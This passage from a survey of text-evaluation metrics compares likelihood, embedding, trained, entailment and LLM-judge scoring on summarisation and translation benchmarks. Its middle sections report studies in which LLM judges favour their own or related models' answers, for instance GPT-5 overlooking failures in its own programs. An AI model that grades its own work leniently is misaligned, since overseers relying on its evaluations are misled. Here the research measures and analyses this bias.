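The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B, which gave weighted grades as in G-Eval. The table shows their bias on English sentences generated from structured data, before and after an attempted remedy.

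| Quality | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama2-13B before | Llama2-13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| All combined | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

For GPT-3.5, the bias was strongest for relevance (0.43) and weakest for fluency (0.26). Ohi and colleagues expected a pattern like this because fluency depends only on the text and is closely tied to likelihood, while a judge can grade relevance and data coverage only by comparing the text with its input. If they are right, the bias is worst where a user most needs the judge to check the facts. But the pattern has exceptions. GPT-3.5's bias was the same for text structure as for correctness, and its bias for grammar was 0.46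 in a second task, correcting ungrammatical sentences.

The figures for GPT-3.5 are also weaker evidence because the model didn't provide log-probabilities for existing text, so the researchers used Llama2-13B's as an approximation. The 0.38 therefore shows that GPT-3.5 overrated text to which Llama2-13B assigned high probability. Llama2-13B is the only judge whose own probabilities the researchers measured, and its overall bias was 0.17.

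Length could also explain part of the result. The formula sums log-probabilities, which favours short texts. A sentence that leaves out half the data would be short and incomplete. A judge that missed the omission would overrate the sentence, and this would count as likelihood bias even if smooth wording had no effect on the judge.

The remedy was to show the judge eight examples on which it had been especially biased, with their human ratings. The original prompt also contained eight examples, chosen at random. For GPT-3.5, the overall bias fell from 0.38 to 0.32, and the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Agreement improved much more than the bias fell, so the examples probably helped in other ways too, for instance by showing how people grade difficult cases. The method needs human ratings to find the examples, and eight long articles with summaries would take up a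 lot of space in a prompt.

### Familiar text and the judge's own text

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, looked for a similar effect in GPT-4's grades for the SummEval summaries. They grouped the summaries by grade and computed each group's average perplexity under GPT-3, an older model. "Consistency" again means faithfulness to the article.

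| Grade | Coherence, GPT-4 | Coherence, experts | Consistency, GPT-4 | Consistency, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no summaries | 7.03 | 7.05 | 7.47 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.61 | 7.42 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.46 | 7.07 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.83 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.06 | 6.43 |

The experts also tended to give higher grades to more predictable summaries, but GPT-4's grades were more closely tied to perplexity, especially for coherence. For consistency, part of the difference may arise because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5, while GPT-4 often gave low grades. If nearly every summary gets a 5, the average perplexity of that group must be close to the overall average, whatever the graders' preferences.

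The perplexity of the articles gives a cleaner comparison. Articles whose summaries GPT-4 scored 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those whose summaries it scored 5. When experts gave the scores, the averages were almost equal, at 7.67 and 7.63. GPT-4 thus seems to have marked summaries down when the article itself was hard to predict. The pattern was much weaker for consistency (7.86 and 7.44).

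Language models tend to assign high likelihood to their own output, as the GPT-2 and BART scorers did, so a likelihood bias would make a judge favour its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested whether likelihood explains self-preference in prompted judges, using a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models.

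GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges. It agreed with people in 94.5% of cases (1,852 of 1,960) when they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% (118 of 278) when they preferred the other model's. The bias is the difference between these two rates, 0.520. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred a plain list, while GPT-4 chose its own answer, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings.

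The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six judges they could test this way favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text.

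No perplexities were available for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the evidence for this conclusion excludes the judge with the largest bias. The six judges were small open models from 2023 or earlier, and two of them, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, didn't fit the pattern. In another test, the judgments of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also varied with perplexity more strongly than people's did.

### Is probable text simply better?

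A judge may favour probable text because probable text is often better, as the expert grades in SummEval also suggest. Comparing the judge with people partly answers this objection, but on open questions the human preference may be a matter of taste, so a judge that differs from it isn't always wrong.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, so most of its apparent self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Having judges reason at length before the verdict reduced such errors.

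The 86% doesn't show that the model favoured the answer because it was its own, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their version of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% of being the better one, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. This comparison used only 20 problems, but across all the experiments the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On XSum news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries.

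These results also limit how much familiarity can explain. A judge's own text should be more predictable to it than another model's text, yet swapping the two usually made little difference to the vote. Familiarity could still matter if all the models' answers were about equally predictable. If the judge often chooses wrong answers, a user who wants to catch errors has little reason to care who wrote them.

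*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The models strongly preferred model-written text, whether or not they had written it. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Beyond this shared preference, models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment could reliably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more. A shared likelihood bias would produce this pattern if models find one another's text more predictable than human text, but so would a shared liking for sales language or detail. The analysis didn't include probabilities, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

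At least one recent result suggests that authorship matters. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether programs would pass specific tests, which a computer could verify. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in programs by unrelated models. GPT-5's failures may have been harder to spot than those of weaker models, which would inflate this ratio. However, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after controlling for difficulty and the judge's quality.

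*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge that a response was its own or another model's also changed the score. Perplexity can't explain this effect because the response was identical. In the same study, judges scored selections that they or other models had made, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. The label effect shows that familiarity isn't the only cause of self-preference, but most evaluations don't label the author, so the importance of the label effect in ordinary use is unclear.

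### Audits from 2026

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured both the probabilities and the verdicts of the same judges, which the studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not do. The judges came from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged responses from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own responses, so the study concerns preference for related models.

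The gap between a judge's support for its own model family and its support for the others mostly reflected which family wrote the best responses, with a correlation of 0.95. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's responses. Each of the four families got more support from its own judge than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Responses from the judge's own family were also much more predictable to it. Their mean log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other responses, which correspond to average token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. In a statistical model of the verdicts, the coefficient for belonging to the same family was 0.299, or about 35% better odds of the judge's support. Adding the difference in log-probability to the model reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% better odds.

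Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean predictability causes 61% of the effect. Adding a variable to this kind of model can change the coefficients for technical reasons. Related models may also share training data that makes a response both easier to predict and more likely to be favored by the judge. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changes how predictable a response is without changing its quality.

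Two human annotators judged the quality of the responses and agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. On those pairs, adding their verdict to the statistical model barely changed the family coefficient, from 0.370 to 0.382. Higher response quality therefore doesn't seem to explain the family effect, though the low agreement makes this a rough check. It also didn't test whether the more predictable responses were better. The log-probabilities cover only the first 400 characters of each response, and all the judges were older open models.

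#### Preference for English

Many judges favour answers in English, and low perplexity might be the reason, since models have read more English than most other languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this preference with multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language, and was told to ignore the language. Most judges still tended to choose the English answer, so some picked a wrong answer over a right one because of its language.

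Perplexity explained only part of this. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for multilingual judging, the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4 when the languages were English and Chinese, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer if the competing answer was in Chinese than if it was also in English. The unexplained part was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

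The true influence of perplexity may be somewhat larger than measured. To separate an answer's content from its phrasing, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style before measuring perplexity, and they couldn't check all the rewrites by hand. Errors in the rewrites would weaken the correlation. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, because a model may use one token for a word in English and several for a word in Yoruba.

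Some judge biases seem to favor the unfamiliar. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for biases automatically and found, among others, a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. This bias concerns what a text says more than how it says it, so a judge could have it and still favor familiar wording. The search counted a bias as real if it raised the judge's error rate at all, so some of its findings may be due to chance.

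#### Older results and current judges

Most of these measurements used models that are no longer current. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted how many verdicts out of 100 changed because of an irrelevant cue, beyond those that changed when they repeated the same prompt. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts for the older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones.

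Other biases developed differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave padded answers higher scores, while the 2026 judges gave them lower ones. Emotional tone and invented citations affected the new judges as much as the old ones. A bias found in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 may have disappeared, reversed or stayed the same, so the 0.38 that Ohi and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 can't be used as an estimate for a current judge.

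Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of emotional tone, which comes close to testing likelihood bias. They rewrote good answers to mathematics and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The answers stayed correct, but their wording became unusual, like the odd but true sentence about the company's profit. The change in tone affected the grades given by the 2026 judges. Likelihood bias could explain this, but the study reports neither the probabilities of the rewritten answers nor human ratings of them, and people might also find an angry solution to an equation less clear.

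The study focused on typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Like G-Eval, they use the probability of the verdict, and most are language models trained further for this purpose. They were more biased than the 2026 judges. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The order of the answers also affected all eight models.

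Two of these models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the ordinary judges. Telling the judge that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 in 100 verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 in 100 for the two models built on it. So the size of a bias can depend on further training and on how the verdict is obtained, even when the underlying model is the same.

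## Comparison with embedding-based, trained and entailment metrics

Embedding-based, trained and entailment metrics don't add up the token probabilities of the hypothesis, so a common phrase doesn't automatically raise their scores. They can still score a fluent false sentence above a clumsy true one, for reasons that depend on how each metric works.

### BERTScore: matching token vectors

BERTScore needs a reference. A language model such as BERT turns every token of the hypothesis and the reference into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The program then compares the tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a hypothesis with tokens h₁ to hₘ and a reference with tokens r₁ to rₗ,

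precision = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)

recall = (1/l) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the average similarity between each hypothesis token and its most similar reference token. Recall is the average similarity between each reference token and its most similar hypothesis token. The matching is greedy: each token is matched independently, so several tokens can share the same match. Some users give rare words more weight, but Lavie and colleagues used F1 without this weighting in the 2025 translation contest.

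Suppose the reference is "The company's profit fell 12 percent in March." An exact copy has a precision of 1. If a false version replaces "fell" with "rose", nine tokens might have a similarity of 0.98 to the matching reference tokens, and "rose" might have 0.85 to "fell". The precision is then (9 × 0.98 + 0.85) / 10 = 0.967. If the ten tokens of the odd but true "March shaved twelve hundredths off the company's profit" average 0.80, the false sentence scores higher, as it did with the mean log-probability.

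BERTScore has less room than a likelihood metric to correct this. A log-probability has no lower limit, so one factually wrong word can greatly reduce a sentence's score if the scoring model gives that word a very low probability. Cosine similarity can't fall below −1. In this example, the false sentence would score below the odd one only if the similarity of "rose" to its best match were under −0.82, which would require the vectors for "rose" and "fell" to point in nearly opposite directions.

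#### Why "effective" is close to "ineffective"

Opposites usually have similar vectors because the underlying models learn similar vectors for words that fit the same contexts. BERT, for example, is trained largely to fill in hidden words, and both "effective" and "ineffective" fit the gap in "The treatment was ___ in most patients".

In a toy example, each word's vector has three numbers, which represent its topic, its grammatical role and whether it is positive or negative. If "effective" is (3, 3, 1) and "ineffective" is (3, 3, −1), their cosine is 17/19, or 0.89. An unrelated positive adjective such as "tasty", at (0, 3, 1), has a cosine of only 0.73 with "effective". The opposite is closer because it differs only in the third number, which is small. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, but the same thing can happen.

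Tokenisation can add to the problem. If the model splits "ineffective" into "in" and "effective", the second piece matches "effective" in the reference almost perfectly. Recall then barely changes, because every reference token still has a close match.

Vector similarity can also be too low for a correct paraphrase. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, describe a system that lists the weaknesses of scientific papers. They argue that word overlap and cosine similarity underestimate how many known weaknesses a list covers when the phrasing differs, so they use a prompted judge instead. Lan and colleagues make the related point that a few references can't represent every good answer.

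### COMET and BLEURT: predicting human ratings

Trained metrics start from a similar language model and learn to output a rating. BLEURT encodes the hypothesis together with the reference. COMET-22, the version that recent contests use as a baseline, makes one vector each for the source, the hypothesis and the reference, and a small network turns them into a score. COMETKiwi encodes the hypothesis with the source and needs no reference. Training adjusts the network to reduce

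loss = (1/N) Σ (predicted score − human rating)²

over N rated texts. Yuan and colleagues note that COMET can also learn to rank, in which case the network only has to score the better of two translations higher.

The squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average rating of all the texts it can't tell apart. Suppose some fluent translations contain a wrong number. Raters notice the error 60% of the time and give 50 points out of 100, but give 90 when they miss it. The best prediction for these translations is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 66, so the metric learns a score that is too high because raters missed some of the errors.

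The network may not even learn to recognise such cases. If they make up 5% of all fluent translations and the rest should score 90, a network that never checks numbers does best by giving all of them the average score, 88.8. It is then off by only 1.2 points on 95% of the texts, so learning the check would reduce its average error only slightly. Trained metrics should therefore do well on errors that are common in the ratings and visible to raters, and worse on rare ones.

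Training on ratings also ties a metric to the languages and kinds of text that were rated. COMET-22 was trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and one other collection. Lavie and colleagues report that trained metrics do worse on unfamiliar subjects and tend to give low scores to translations into languages with little data, because such translations were usually bad in the training set. Newer metrics use more ratings. MetricX-25 builds on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. It is trained first on general quality scores from the WMT contests of 2015 to 2023, then on a mixture of those scores and expert error annotations. A label in the input indicates which of the two scales to predict.

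### Entailment: testing each claim against the source

An entailment metric uses a classifier that reads a premise and a claim and outputs the probabilities that the premise implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, the metric uses the article or a passage from it as the premise and each summary sentence as a claim, then combines the results.

For the false profit sentence, a good classifier might return 2% for implied, 95% for contradicted and 3% for open. For the odd true sentence, it might return 70%, 2% and 28%, so the true sentence now scores higher. The classifier is trained to classify the relation between the texts, so one wrong word can reverse the result instead of being averaged with nine correct ones.

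Averaging over the sentences of a summary can again dilute an error. If nine sentences have a 95% probability of being implied by the source and the tenth has 2%, the mean is 0.857, which looks good. Taking the lowest value gives 0.02 but makes the metric sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly rejects 5% of faithful sentences, and its mistakes are independent, about 40% of faithful ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one rejected sentence.

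Entailment also doesn't measure omissions. "The company has published its results" follows from the accounts, so it gets a high score even if it is useless. Other metrics combine entailment with question answering. Lan and colleagues describe Q², which generates answers from a chatbot's reply and from its knowledge source, then compares them using an entailment model.

Early entailment metrics showed no advantage in finding fluent false sentences, although entailment should be the best suited of these methods to that task. On the Rank19 triples, the factual-error classifier FactCC was slightly less accurate than BERTScore and well behind BARTScore-CNN. Durmus and colleagues found that scores from FactCC and the entailment metric DAE correlated more strongly with the amount of copied text than with human faithfulness ratings. A classifier that relies on copied wording will accept a false sentence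 assembled from the article's own phrases.

### The 2019 translation data

Yuan and colleagues compared several families of metrics on translations from the 2019 WMT contest. The table shows Kendall's coefficient for two of the seven into-English language pairs and the average across all seven.

| Metric | German | Chinese | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.219 | 0.462 | 0.339 |
| BARTScore, best version | 0.238 | 0.447 | 0.337 |
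| PRISM | 0.199 | 0.434 | 0.326 |
| BLEURT | 0.174 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.430 | 0.317 |
| BARTScore, plain | 0.156 | 0.389 | 0.281 |
| BLEU | 0.054 | 0.321 | 0.206 |

A metric with a Kendall coefficient of τ orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs as people did. COMET therefore ordered about 67% of pairs as people did, BERTScore 66% and BLEU 60%. Apart from BLEU and plain BARTScore, the metrics differ by about one pair in a hundred.

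The versions of BARTScore differ more in their results than COMET and BERTScore do. With an unmodified BART, BARTScore did clearly worse than BERTScore. Fine-tuning on news summaries raised its result to 0.317, fine-tuning on paraphrases raised it to 0.331, and adding the phrase "Such as" raised it to 0.337. On German, the phrase alone moved BARTScore from below COMET to above it. It is still impressive that BARTScore came this close to COMET without training on human ratings. But every metric in the table used a reference, so the comparison doesn't show how well likelihood works when only the source is available.

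### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The 2019 figures are out of date because both the translation systems and the metrics have changed. The next table combines 2025 results for 14 language pairs, from Lavie and colleagues, with 2026 results for eight pairs, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces from the contest's findings. The system columns show soft pairwise accuracy. The segment columns show accuracy in ordering translations of the same source for 2025 and a variant of Pearson's coefficient for 2026, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

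| Metric | Family | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted judge | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | Prompted judge | – | – | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| chrF | Word overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
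| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | Embedding-based | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET XXL | Trained | – | – | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi | Trained, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| UvA-MT | Likelihood, no reference | 0.466 | 0.464 | – | – |

In 2026, the strongest prompted judges led on both systems and segments without using references. The two 2026 columns average 0.830 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.828 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.746 for chrF, 0.736 for COMET-22 and 0.677 for BERTScore. The Tencent team's judge, TransRubric, which also uses Gemini 3.6 Flash but with a more detailed list of error types, reached 0.832.

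Prompting a language model doesn't guarantee a good metric. The judge built on Llama 3.3 averaged 0.697, below chrF, which only counts shared strings of characters. Smaller open models can do well, so size doesn't explain the low score. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score a translation, mark its errors and correct it in one pass. These models agreed with people's rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models did. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the 2026 findings paper under a title that states a similar conclusion, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

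The order of BERTScore and COMET changes from year to year. In 2025 BERTScore was ahead at the system level, 0.770 to 0.709, but some of the competing translation systems had been trained using metrics such as COMET as targets. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and BERTScore fell slightly to 0.764. COMET's poor result therefore seems to come mostly from developers optimising their systems for it. There is no settled explanation for why simple metrics did well at the segment level, though Lavie and colleagues mention the difficult source texts, the paragraph-length segments and the wider range of languages.

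The way references were produced may also have affected the 2026 results. According to WMT (2026), the organisers corrected machine translations or generated and selected references automatically, and no longer had people translate from scratch. These references may share wording with the output of some competing systems, which could make BERTScore, chrF and COMET scores too high or too low.

#### A likelihood metric in the contest

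UvA-MT is the closest to a current test of likelihood scoring in translation. Its developers adjusted a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters so that its likelihoods better matched quality estimates, then used the mean token likelihood as the score. They used no human ratings.

UvA-MT had no success in ranking systems. Its soft pairwise accuracy was 0.466, lower than the 0.509 of a control metric that receives only the source text. The same model also competed as a translator and so scored its own output, but this probably isn't the main cause, because its accuracy fell further, to 0.374, on the smaller group of systems, which were mainly general-purpose models and public translation services.

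UvA-MT is only one metric and can't represent the whole family. It scored from the source alone, which is harder than scoring with a reference, as BARTScore and PRISM did in the 2019 comparison. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the likelihood formula from that of the developers' adjustment. It does show that using a larger, newer model doesn't automatically make mean likelihood a good metric.

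#### What kind of quality the contests measure

A contest's ranking of metrics depends on whether the systems being scored differ mainly in adequacy or in fluency. According to Shayegh and Kazemi, earlier work found that recent WMT collections with expert error annotations lean towards adequacy, which helps metrics sensitive to meaning.

They propose setting the balance by weighting the systems. An algorithm finds the weights closest to equal that produce the desired β, the share of adequacy in the variance. This isn't always possible, because no weighting can push β below the lowest value for any pair of systems or above the highest. For example, if two systems differ by 3 points in adequacy and 1 point in fluency, β for that pair is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If all the systems in a contest are equally fluent, weighting can't turn it into a test of fluency.

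The method would let a developer concerned about fluent errors find the best metric for cases where adequacy is the deciding factor. But it needs ratings that distinguish adequacy errors from fluency errors. In the 2025 contest, the ratings for 14 of the 16 language pairs marked errors without categorizing them, so β can't be calculated for those pairs.

### Which errors each family misses

Most modern metrics detect a change to a single word. In the single-change tests by Karpinska and colleagues, PRISM and BARTScore both detected over 95% of critical errors, although metrics based on language models penalised a wrong number only lightly. The differences between families of metrics are clearer on other challenge sets, which don't depend on a single wrong word.

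#### Fluent additions

CoDrift, a challenge set in the 2025 contest, contains 3,326 translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. A language model wrote several continuations for each source, with controlled differences in length and closeness to the topic. Lavie and colleagues report that trained reference-free metrics, including COMETKiwi and versions of MetricX, often give these translations high scores.

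The calculations suggest that other families of metrics should detect this error more easily. An entailment classifier would treat each irrelevant sentence as a separate unsupported claim. In BERTScore, the added tokens would lack close matches in the reference and lower precision, although recall would stay high. A likelihood score should also fall, because many tokens are improbable given the source, not just one. This effect would weaken as the text goes on, since each irrelevant sentence makes the next more predictable. These are predictions from the formulas, not results from CoDrift.

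#### The wrong language or script

Some translation systems in 2025 wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of the required Cyrillic, or mixed other languages into Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if a rater gave it less than 10 out of 100, and tested whether a low metric score could flag such translations. The table shows F1, which combines the share of catastrophic translations flagged with the share of flags that were correct.

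| Detector | Serbian | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 86% | 78% |
| Claude 4 (prompted judge) | 73% | 61% |
| UvA-MT (likelihood) | 69% | 49% |
| COMETKiwi (trained, no reference) | 55% | 58% |
| BERTScore (embedding-based) | 50% | 51% |
| COMET-22 (trained) | 42% | 30% |
| Control that receives only the source | 8% | 18% |

UvA-MT failed at ranking systems, but in this test it came sixth of 45 automatic metrics, averaged over six languages. The contrast fits the findings on detached translations, where low probability was a good warning sign. A text in the wrong script is improbable at nearly every token. The researchers chose each metric's threshold on the same data they tested it on, so all the percentages are somewhat optimistic.

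#### Two correct translations

GAMBIT+ tests for the opposite problem, a difference in score between equally correct texts. Its source sentences mention a person's occupation without revealing their gender. Each has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise identical, so a sound metric should score them almost equally. The set covers 33 language pairs.

All the metrics in the analysis showed a significant difference. After rescaling, the average gap was over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but under 4% for several variants of COMET that also use other translations or examples. Most metrics gave higher scores to the masculine version overall, but often gave higher scores to the feminine one for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

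The decomposition of the likelihood score predicts this result. The source supports both versions equally, so the difference can come only from how common each wording is. The figure for rankedCOMET needs more caution because the metric converts COMET-22's scores into ranks, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one when many translations have similar scores.

#### Bad references and unusual inputs

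Errors in a reference mislead embedding-based metrics most. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs with very good references to pairs whose references had ranked in the middle of the field. BERTScore's system-level agreement with human judgments was 0.148 lower in the second group, while COMET-22's was 0.043 lower. If a reference contains a false detail, BERTScore gives a higher score to a hypothesis that repeats it. COMET-22 also uses the source text, which may partly protect it from such errors.

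All families of metrics have difficulty with languages that have little data. On a challenge set of 12,768 rated translations in 11 language pairs involving African languages, most metrics had a Spearman correlation below 0.4 with human adequacy ratings. On another challenge set, some metrics gave unexpected scores to empty translations.

According to the programme published by Machine Translate, the 2026 contest added more sets, including QEbreak, which tests whether metrics treat omissions and additions differently.

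The families make different mistakes, so a combination could do better than any one of them. Jangra and de Wynter measure how much more of the variation in human ratings two metrics explain together than one does alone. In their study of rewritten texts, combining metrics helped most with style, where it roughly doubled the result of the best individual metric. They didn't include likelihood or entailment metrics, so whether a likelihood score adds anything to an entailment check remains to be tested.

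### Fluency in human ratings

Trained metrics such as COMET and BLEURT learn from human ratings. If raters tend to assume that fluent text is correct, the metrics will learn to score fluent but wrong text too highly. A correlation study won't reveal this, because the human ratings it uses for testing have the same bias.

There is some evidence that fluency biases readers' judgments of accuracy. Shayegh and Kazemi cite a 2018 study by Martindale and Carpuat, which found that a translation's fluency affects users' trust in it independently of its adequacy. Trust isn't the same as a quality rating, though, and ordinary users are less careful than professional annotators. SummEval offers a closer parallel, in which crowd workers rated a fluent summary with factual errors slightly higher for consistency than a garbled but accurate one, while experts rated it far lower. This is only one pair of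 summaries, but it suggests that the bias depends heavily on who does the rating.

Even unbiased experts have to reward fluency, because the usual scoring scheme deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. A perfectly written translation with one serious mistranslation therefore gets the same score as an accurate translation with five awkward phrases, and a metric trained on these scores learns the same weighting.

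The 2025 contest also shows how well a metric can perform using only a translation's wording. One of its control metrics was trained on human ratings, as COMET was, but receives only the translation. Without the source or a reference, it can't measure whether the translation is correct. The table compares its soft pairwise accuracy with that of other metrics, both for all systems and for those that developers probably hadn't tuned on a metric.

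| Metric | Receives | All systems | Untuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only control | Source | 0.509 | 0.495 |
| Translation-only control | Translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation and reference | 0.709 | 0.770 |

On the untuned systems, the translation-only control beat the source-only control by about two thirds as much as COMET-22 did. It also did better than COMETKiwi, which is given the source and could in principle check the translation's meaning against it.

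These numbers show that a metric can learn much of what it needs to match human ratings without comparing the meanings of two texts. They don't prove that the raters were biased, because systems that write well usually also translate accurately, and some faults, such as output in the wrong language, are visible without the source. To measure any bias directly, researchers would have to show raters the same error in a smooth sentence and a clumsy one and compare how often they notice it.

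### Requirements and typical failures

The table compares the families in typical use. Individual metrics can differ, and the last column describes a tendency, not a certain outcome.

| Family | What it needs | Computation | What it catches best | How it fails on a fluent false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (BARTScore, GPTScore, PRISM) | A source or reference, and token probabilities; no ratings | One pass through the scoring model, or two for PMI or both directions | Text detached from its source, the wrong language, and small changes to an otherwise identical text | One improbable token disappears among many probable ones |
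| Embedding-based (BERTScore) | A good reference; no ratings or token probabilities | One pass through an encoder for each text, then a comparison of all token pairs | Missing or unrelated content | The wrong word has a vector close to that of the right one |
| Trained (COMET, BLEURT) | Thousands of human ratings for training, and a source, a reference or both | One pass through an encoder, after costly training | Broad differences in quality of the kind found in its training data | It hasn't learned to check rare errors, or has learned the raters' leniency |
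| Entailment (FactCC, DAE) | A source and a classifier trained on labelled examples; no reference or quality ratings | One pass for each sentence, and more for long sources | Contradictions and unsupported claims | The classifier trusts wording that it recognises from the source |
| Prompted judge (Gemini, GPT) | Instructions and a source; a reference is optional, and most judges need no token probabilities | Usually the most, especially if the judge writes out its reasoning | The widest range of errors, if the model is strong | It overlooks an error that it would have made itself, or overrates familiar wording |

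## What a score tells its user and what it hides

A likelihood metric gives each text a single score. Even when these scores agree fairly well with human ratings on average, the user has to work out whether −1.4 is good and why one text scored lower than another.

### A number without a natural scale

A mean log-probability can be anything from 0 downwards, and no value separates good text from bad. Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT*, used BARTScore to evaluate an assistant that answers chip designers' questions. They call the raw scores "difficult to explain" and divide them into the score that the reference answer gets when the model is conditioned on that same reference:

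precision = score(reference given reference) / score(answer given reference)

recall = score(reference given reference) / score(reference given answer)

An exact copy of the reference gets 1, and other answers normally fall between 0 and 1. The result isn't a percentage of anything, although it looks like one. In the PRISM example about Jason's university, a copy of the reference scored −0.13 and the correct paraphrase with "attended" scored −0.57, so the same formula would give the paraphrase 23%. On 100 questions from engineers, Shi and colleagues' best model scored 44.6% on rescaled BARTScore and 85.2% on BERTScore, but neither figure is the share of correct answers.

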